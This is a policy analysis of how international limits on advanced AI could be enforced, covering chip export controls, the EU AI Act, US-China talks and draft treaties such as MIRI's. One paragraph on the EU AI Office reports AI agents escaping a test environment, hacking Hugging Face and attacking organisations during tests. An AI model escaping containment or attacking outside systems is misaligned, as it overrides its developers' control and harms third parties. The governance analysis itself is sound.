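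The effect of the controls is harder to judge. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on chips, not a lack of money. But DeepSeek trained the model that made it famous on about 2,000 of the weaker chips Nvidia designed for China. The controls have made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers but haven't stopped them from building capable models.

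China has been building its own supply of AI chips. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year, though some private estimates were several times higher. Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it has to print fine patterns in several passes with older ones, which is slower and spoils more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine that produced the light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

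In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. He thought China was "probably many years behind" with its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent has a political interest in that assessment. The low number of orders is also ambiguous, because Beijing had discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's chips in 2025. By turning down better chips to develop its own, China is preparing for a time when no other country can cut off its supply.

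These US chip controls show how enforcement through chips would work and what might go wrong, although they don't enforce a ruling, because no international body asked for them. Washington relaxed and tightened its limits several times in two years, partly as bargaining moves in a trade war. President Trump recently suggested that he might allow sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, Head Topics reports. Other countries could not rely on a government to enforce rulings if it bargains with its sanctions.

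### The EU AI Act

The EU has one well-known developer of large models, Mistral in Paris, and little of the world's AI compute, but it has about 450 million consumers. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever the company trained it. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

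The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the EU market, and fine the company (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million, which includes all the largest developers.

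The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored the models after release, and the companies replied.

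In July OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during tests. According to Virkkunen, quoted in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the AI Office asked both companies on 6 November how many such incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. The companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but she said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that developers themselves did not always know what their agents were doing.

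The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that officials planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. Four months after its powers took effect, the Commission had not fined any developer or restricted any model.

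*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The law exempts some research and testing before a model goes on sale, and the agents escaped during tests. But KultureGeek points out that the duties for models with systemic risk also cover risks from their development. The Commission's case is therefore plausible for a model that a company already sells in Europe, and weaker for one it has only used internally.

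A penalty could also take years. A draft of the procedural rules gives the Commission five years to impose a fine, and any of six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Developers replace their best models every few months, so a fine can punish a company but will rarely stop a dangerous model in time. Restricting market access would be quicker. A company can also choose not to release models in Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024, blaming regulation.

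The EU also faces opposition from the United States. Bloomberg reports that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and that formal proceedings could raise tensions. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under a different law. Later that month the United States barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind that law, from entering the country. The EU did not cancel the fine, so American opposition did not prevent enforcement in that case, though it may have made officials more cautious about the next one.

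### What Washington and Beijing have accepted

Neither great power has accepted a binding international limit on AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal safety controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty, though Trump called it "morally binding".

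The talks between the United States and China have so far produced very little that either side could be accused of breaking:

- In May 2026 the two presidents agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24.
- The first round took place in September as part of their trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.
- On 26 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a further round in November. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, describes its announcement).
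- Its text gave no starting date for the channel and did not define an incident, the Greek site InfoCom noted.

The two governments set the next round for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. It is unclear whether that meeting took place. The presidents did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

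The United Nations General Assembly has created two new bodies on AI, neither of which can bind a state. The Independent International Scientific Panel, which has forty members and a three-year term, assesses evidence. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations because they thought that would politicise the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for all 193 members. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, and Tanner and colleagues report that its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

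The United States objects to international control of AI both in principle and because of its rivalry with China. In February 2026 it voted against appointing the scientific panel, arguing that governing AI was not the UN's job. The General Assembly approved the appointment by 117 votes to 2. VOA reports that President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" because he thinks it would destroy the technology's potential. Treasury Secretary Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, but he still sees a use for talks. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, his aims are to prevent misunderstandings, share methods of testing advanced models and alert each other to serious incidents. In May he also wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state groups.

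China presents itself as the supporter of international rules. A foreign ministry spokesman told reporters in September that the UN should have the central role in a fair system of AI governance and that China would keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua. China has also founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials describe as a platform for cooperation on innovation. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July. China gives up little by taking this position while the United States blocks any binding rule, so the position is weak evidence of what China would accept if inspectors asked to see its data centres.

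American policy may shift. CNA reports that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced AI development. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes hopes in Brussels for a global deal after those elections. But Trump can veto legislation until January 2029, and any treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

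### Who could block a rule and who could enforce one

The United States and China could each block a rule on AI without using their Security Council vetoes, by declining to apply it to the developers and data centres on their own territory. No other government could send inspectors there without permission.

| Where the developer works | Who could stop it within days | Who could slow it over several years |
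|---|---|---|
| United States | The American government | Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, by withholding chips, memory and machines |
| China | The Chinese government | The United States, with help from the same three and Japan |
| Elsewhere, on imported chips | The local government, or an American cloud company under orders | The United States, almost alone |

The US government could probably enforce rules against a developer in a third country if it chose to, because the developer would need American-designed chips and no other supplier could provide enough substitutes.

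The United States has also begun to organise the suppliers. Tanner and colleagues describe Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chip supply chains that grew to 24 signatories in June 2026, when the Netherlands, Germany and the EU joined. Japan and South Korea had signed earlier, and Taiwan endorsed its principles separately. The declaration is non-binding and aims to secure supplies, not to limit any country's AI. But a pilot project with Panama's ports and customs service would trace semiconductor shipments from origin to destination, and an international inspection body would need much the same records to locate chips.

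The smaller suppliers have leverage over an American developer only in theory. Taiwan would have to cut off chips to the country that protects it. The EU can impose fines and close its market, which might change how a company tests its models but could not stop it from training one in the United States. China could cut off minerals, as it threatened to in 2025, but that would hurt the whole American industry and much of the industry elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, who thinks Beijing needs to hold off on reimposing its rare-earth controls because doing so would wreck the truce. But it also reports signs that Beijing was already considering some retaliation.

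If both great powers supported a rule, they could enforce it on about nine-tenths of the known compute through their own police and courts. The main problem would then be convincing each power that the other was enforcing it.

Domestic chip production would make it harder for outsiders to enforce rules on either China or the United States. Once China can make enough good chips at home, refusing to sell it any will deprive it of much less, so in the earlier formula *a* approaches 1 and B approaches zero. Other governments would also lose information. An exporter knows roughly how many chips it has sold to a country, but nobody outside China would reliably know how many chips Chinese factories had made for Chinese data centres. Each new TSMC factory in Arizona similarly reduces what Taiwan could withhold from the United States.

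If the 2028 and 2030 dates for a Chinese extreme ultraviolet machine are about right, the West may be able to limit China's compute for only a few more years, plus the time Chinese factories need to reach volume production. China might accept inspections today in return for better chips, but it would have much less reason to do so once it no longer needed to import any.

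## How proposed AI agreements would be enforced

Researchers have drafted several binding agreements on AI, though no government has adopted one. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group. Its fifteen draft articles would halt progress, possibly for decades, towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI's researchers expect superintelligence to threaten human survival if companies build it with today's methods. Scher and colleagues say they are not experts in international law and call their numbers guesses, but their draft is specific enough to show how a violation would be handled, from the first suspicion to the penalty.

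### The coalition led by the United States and China

The two countries are the only founding members of the coalition's Executive Council, though they may admit others. The Council acts by consensus. A technical body below it writes the detailed rules, keeps a register of chips and coordinates inspections. Either founder can veto the technical body's decisions.

The main limits apply to training, the computation that creates or changes an AI model.

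| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing beforehand |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban would start at 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, well below the frontier. DeepSeek used about four times that much to train R1, and the EU presumes a "systemic risk" only above 10²⁵. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms and chips. It presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser would have to prove the violation but not the developer's intent.

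Members would have 120 days to register every cluster with more processing power than sixteen of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, and to house it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. Governments would have to update the register every 90 days and get approval before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified its destruction. Inspectors would track new chips from the memory and processor factories to the data centre. Members would normally refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement.

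Taiwan, which makes most of these chips, is a difficult case because China claims it and most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear sites, which the IAEA inspects through an agreement that includes the United States.

A member that suspects a violation sends a complaint to the government concerned, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Council can then order a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, order the state to give up chips or call for sanctions.

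The draft also allows "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to seizing chips and bombing data centres. A member should normally try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council first, but it can act on credible evidence alone, without the Council's permission. It must publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. The other members promise not to retaliate or treat a measured action as aggression.

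The consensus rule protects the two founders, the United States and China, as fully as the veto protects permanent members of the Security Council. Neither can be subjected to a challenge inspection or an adverse finding without its own consent, because the draft does not require an accused member to abstain. If the United States attacked a Chinese data centre, it could block a finding that the attack was unjustified. Routine checks are harder to stop, because members accept continuous verification at declared sites without a vote. Once those checks break down, each founder has to rely on its own intelligence services and Protective Actions.

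The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets a member withdraw with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". During that year, the member must hand over its chip clusters and chip-making equipment or permanently disable them, and it remains a possible target of Protective Actions afterwards. These terms are much stricter than those of the nuclear treaty that North Korea left. But a government that leaves to build a banned model is unlikely to give up its chips first. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, but don't include them in the draft.

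### What inspectors could prove

Inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can count operations. An undeclared cluster is a violation whatever its owner uses it for. As with the ballast-tank rule that Chayes and Chayes described, inspectors check equipment instead of conduct. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

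Proving what a known data centre is doing is harder, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so inspectors could allow only slow cables. They could also repeat a sample of the declared work and compare the results. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent methods, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. They find the combination promising, but caution that many of these technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip features able to withstand covert tampering by a capable state are two to five years away.

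If inspectors cannot tell what a cluster is doing, MIRI's draft agreement requires its owner to switch it off. This moves the burden of proof to the owner and avoids long arguments over ambiguous evidence. The danger is that a party may comply but be unable to prove it, as happened to Iraq, which had largely disarmed by 2003.

### Other designs

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. This treaty has the same compute limits and Protective Actions as the MIRI draft but distributes power differently. Its fifteen-seat council reserves five seats for the permanent members of the Security Council and decides most matters by majority, without a veto. If every member voted, eight could order an inspection in the United States or China over the objections of both. The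 IAEA board similarly referred Iran to the Security Council over Russian and Chinese objections. The treaty's council could issue a finding against a great power's wishes, but that power would have less reason to join and could still refuse to open the site.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes enforcing AI standards through trade. A new organisation would certify whole jurisdictions after checking that their laws and regulators upheld common standards. Member states would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to export chips to them. The idea draws on the Financial Action Task Force's lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Import bans would put strong pressure on a small exporting country, but few countries could afford to ban such a broad range of American or Chinese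 goods. The plan does not cover military AI.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on threats of sabotage instead of a treaty. They argue that a state which saw a rival approaching dominance in AI would attack the rival's project, first through cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres, and that fear of this should deter each side from seeking dominance. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Such deterrence needs no vote, so it could work against a permanent member of the UN Security Council. But there is no public finding, and each government judges from its own secret intelligence how close its rival is to dominance. A mistake could lead to an attack on a harmless project.

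*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes an agreement that could start without either superpower. It would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. The EU and India together would just meet both thresholds. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and imports of AI services, and agree in advance on a penalty for crossing each red line. The penalties would escalate from tighter export controls to sanctions and embargoes, and then to complete economic isolation. All members would impose them together. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence.

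Fixing the penalties in advance addresses the sanctioners' dilemma, in which every state waits for another to act. It also makes retaliating against members individually harder for a great power, although the United States could still offer individual governments a deal to leave. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that middle powers cannot match the United States or China across the whole range of AI technology. The technologies they do control, such as lithography machines and memory, would give them only slow leverage over an American developer. According to the proposal itself, complete isolation may fail if a superpower believes superintelligence is close.

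| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Who could stop it | Penalty | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI coalition | Banned run, undeclared chips or restricted research | The Council, by consensus | The United States or China | Loss of chips, sanctions | Member governments |
| MIRI Protective Actions | Credible evidence of such a violation | Any member | Nobody beforehand | Sabotage, seizure, force | The member that acts |
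| The book's treaty | As in the MIRI coalition | Majority of fifteen | No single state | As in the MIRI coalition | Member governments |
| Certification | A country fails to enforce the standards | A new organisation | Large importers that keep trading | Import bans, chip controls | Customs services |
| Threatened sabotage | A rival nears dominance | The rival's opponent | Nobody beforehand | Cyberattacks, then bombing | Intelligence services, armed forces |
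| Middle powers | A country crosses a red line | Members, under penalties fixed in advance | Members that refuse to join in | Trade limits, then isolation | Member governments |

### The same violation in two countries

Suppose the MIRI draft is in force and a government secretly uses 10,000 chips for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit. Each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the run takes about 29 days. The government could be one that imports all its chips and has no seat on the Executive Council, or one that makes its chips in its own factories and has seats on both the Executive Council and the Security Council. Neither the United States nor China fits the second description exactly yet, because neither makes enough good chips at home.

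| Step | State that imports its chips | Permanent member that makes its own |
|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | Inspectors refuse | The rival's inspectors refuse |
| Detection | Foreign sales records, satellites, power use | Satellites, power use and spies, but no foreign sales records |
| Challenge inspection | Works if Washington and Beijing agree | The accused can refuse consent |
| Finding and sanctions | Work if Washington and Beijing agree | The accused can refuse consent |
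| Appeal to the Security Council | Works if no permanent member objects | The accused can veto measures |
| Cutting off chips | Works over several years | Has little effect |
| Sabotage or force | Possible | Possible, at the risk of a major war |

Suppose another member notices the data centre in the importing state on day three and complains. The government there must explain itself by day eight. If the Council orders an inspection immediately, inspectors can enter on day nine, when the run is less than a third complete. The procedure takes six days, so it can interrupt the run only if someone notices before about day 23.

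The inspectors cannot make the government stop, but the other members can threaten to stop selling it chips. MIRI points out that chips wear out and become obsolete, so a country without new ones would gradually lose its capacity. A cutoff would not affect the chips already running. Somebody would have to sabotage or attack the site to end a run this month against the host's will.

If the chip-making state is accused, the Council procedure ends when its government withholds consent. The rival power could still publish its evidence, impose sanctions or threaten sabotage. It would be acting on its own, though the agreement would have helped it by setting a clear limit and producing years of inspection data.

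The earlier inequality, C ≤ R + B + pS, shows how the choices differ. As before, let C be 10, R be 2 and S be 20, and let access to foreign chips be worth 8. A state that can replace a tenth of that supply loses 7.2 if it is excluded, so B is 7.2 and the state complies if the chance of a further sanction is at least 4 percent. A state that can replace nine-tenths loses only 0.8, so it complies only if that chance is at least 36 percent. These numbers are illustrative. They also give both states the same S, although a great power would probably suffer less from most sanctions.

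The two cases become more alike if a Security Council member protects the importing state, as Russia protected Syria, because the protector can withhold consent on that state's behalf. They also become more alike if a company starts a training run without its government's approval, because either government could then cut off the electricity the same day, much as Beijing acted against the factories that released CFC-11.

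### How much time an enforcer has

The length of a run is its number of operations divided by the combined speed of its chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ a second. They reach 10²⁶ operations after 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days.

| Size of run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP, approval needed | 7 hours | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
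| 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI's limit | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |

Few international procedures have moved fast enough to stop a run at MIRI's limit.

| Process | Time taken | Before a 10²⁴ run on 10,000 chips ended? | Before a 10²⁶ run ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council embargo on Iraq, 1990 | 4 days from the invasion | No | Yes |
| ICJ order to Russia, 2022 | 18 days from Ukraine's request | No | Yes |
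| Snapback on Iran, 2025 | 30 days from notification | No | Yes |
| League sanctions on Italy, 1935 | 46 days from the invasion | No | Yes |
| End of the American steel tariffs | About 20 months from their start | No | No |
| First Council sanctions on North Korea | Over three years from the 2003 referral | No | No |
| Permission for Brazil to retaliate over cotton | About seven years from the complaint | No | No |

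MIRI's own procedure is also too slow at this limit, since more than about 4,800 such chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP before the six days ended. The draft therefore depends mainly on inspectors already on site who can refuse approval before the run starts. They would notice an unauthorised run at a registered data centre early unless the government expelled them, which would itself be a warning.

Scher and colleagues chose this limit because it is below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms, with a margin for better algorithms. The coalition could therefore probably survive failing to detect one such run. A violator that wanted to go much further would have to trade speed for secrecy. A cluster of 1,000 chips might go unnoticed but would take about eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, while 100,000 chips would take a month but need a building that satellites could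 easily detect.

A penalty is much less effective if it comes after the training run ends. An enforcer can remove uranium or dismantle centrifuges, but a finished model is a file that its owner can copy to other sites. A state with 10,000 chips that gave notice of withdrawal and then refused to surrender them could also pass 10²⁶ FLOP before the twelve-month notice period ended. Scher and colleagues accept that destroying existing chips and factories might give enforcers a decade or more, but they would keep the chips because existing models are so useful.

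### Would the great powers bind themselves?

Critics can reasonably expect the United States and China to exempt themselves, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council did when they gave themselves vetoes. The MIRI draft sets the same compute limits for both founders and lets each inspect the other, but neither can be outvoted. Arms control gives some reason to think they might comply anyway. Under a 1991 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each accepted a ceiling of 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads and hundreds of inspections, although no council could punish either. Each had a reason to comply because if it stopped, the other could stop too.

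Reciprocity may work less well for agreements on superintelligence. A government that believed superintelligence would kill everyone would gain nothing by resuming the race after its rival cheated, so its threat to do so would not be credible. A government without that belief might resume the race as soon as it suspected cheating. In 2019 the United States accused Russia of violating a treaty on medium-range missiles and withdrew, ending the treaty's limits on both countries.

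Other critics expect China to evade the rules, and smuggling gives them some support. The median estimate cited earlier is that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. If that is right, some could remain outside the register. That many chips in one place would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about three weeks.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China several ways to check on each other, since each would suspect the other of hiding chips. The agreement's technical body must share all its information with both governments, which also use their own satellites and spies. Members must protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, and each country could face up to twenty challenge inspections a year. These measures should make it difficult to conceal a large project. They are less useful if China refuses a challenge inspection, which the draft allows both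 China and the United States to do as founding members.

The most immediate obstacle is American refusal, since President Trump opposes global regulation of AI. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist, but expect leaders to act once they understand the danger. MIRI's *The Coalition* compares the proposed partnership to the alliance of the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. But Germany had already attacked when that alliance formed. American and Chinese leaders do not agree that superintelligence is a comparable threat, and they will probably never face evidence as clear as an invasion.

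Under MIRI's staged plan, the two governments would begin with a joint declaration, then set up secure communication channels, disclose data centre locations confidentially and announce large training runs in advance. Binding limits would come later. The AI incident channel announced in September 2026 resembles one of these early steps, but neither government has promised to disclose data centres or training runs. The middle-power proposal can begin without the United States, but its members would then have much less control over the most important developers.

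### Would attacks on data centres start a war?

A state with nuclear weapons might use force in response to the bombing of a data centre, whatever it had promised in a treaty. MIRI's *Summary* presents the draft agreement as a way to avoid such a conflict, because the agreement provides for verification, dispute resolution and orderly withdrawal. Military action would be narrow and happen only if other methods failed. Scher and colleagues also argue that stating the threat openly makes it more effective, since governments know in advance what would provoke an attack.

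That argument is strongest when the target is weak and the evidence is public. The Soviet and American governments avoided attacking each other's nuclear programmes partly because neither could be sure of surviving the response. The same fear would make a strike on a great power's data centre less likely, and that power's government would know this. Cyberattacks are less likely to start a war, but they may only delay a training run, because engineers can restart it from a saved copy of the model.

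The legal basis for using force is also weak. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence against an "armed attack", and a training run is not an armed attack in the ordinary sense. Both the MIRI draft and the middle-power plan stretch self-defence to cover dangerous AI development. A member might be held to have accepted this by signing, but a non-member has not agreed to it, and under Article 103 the Charter prevails over other treaties.

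Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent, but inspectors lost their access because of those strikes. After a similar strike on a data centre, the targeted government could move its surviving chips and models, and the coalition might lose track of them.

### How long a compute limit would last

Compute limits are based on the assumption that a more capable model needs more computation, but developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in roughly 4.2 years, and the draft agreement requires no approval below that level. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that needs no registration, could then train it in about a week.

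Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a sevenfold reduction on its own. A similar jump would save about two years at once. Inspectors would get little warning, and a method that needed few chips might escape the register entirely.

The technical body can lower the limits as algorithms improve, but each reduction subjects more small clusters to inspection, and these are the hardest to find. The MIRI draft therefore also restricts research. For runs that need approval, inspectors would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Governments would interview researchers, place auditors in some organisations and monitor where people with relevant expertise worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make such monitoring conceivable.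 But a few researchers with ordinary computers could develop a new method in private, and neither satellites nor chip registers would detect this work.

Such monitoring also gives governments powers they could abuse. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Scher and colleagues reply that narrow legal authority, transparency and international control could limit the abuse. They consider this abuse a smaller danger than superintelligence controlled by perhaps one to ten people. A great power could still accept these safeguards abroad and ignore them at home, since the coalition's Council could not rule against it without its consent.
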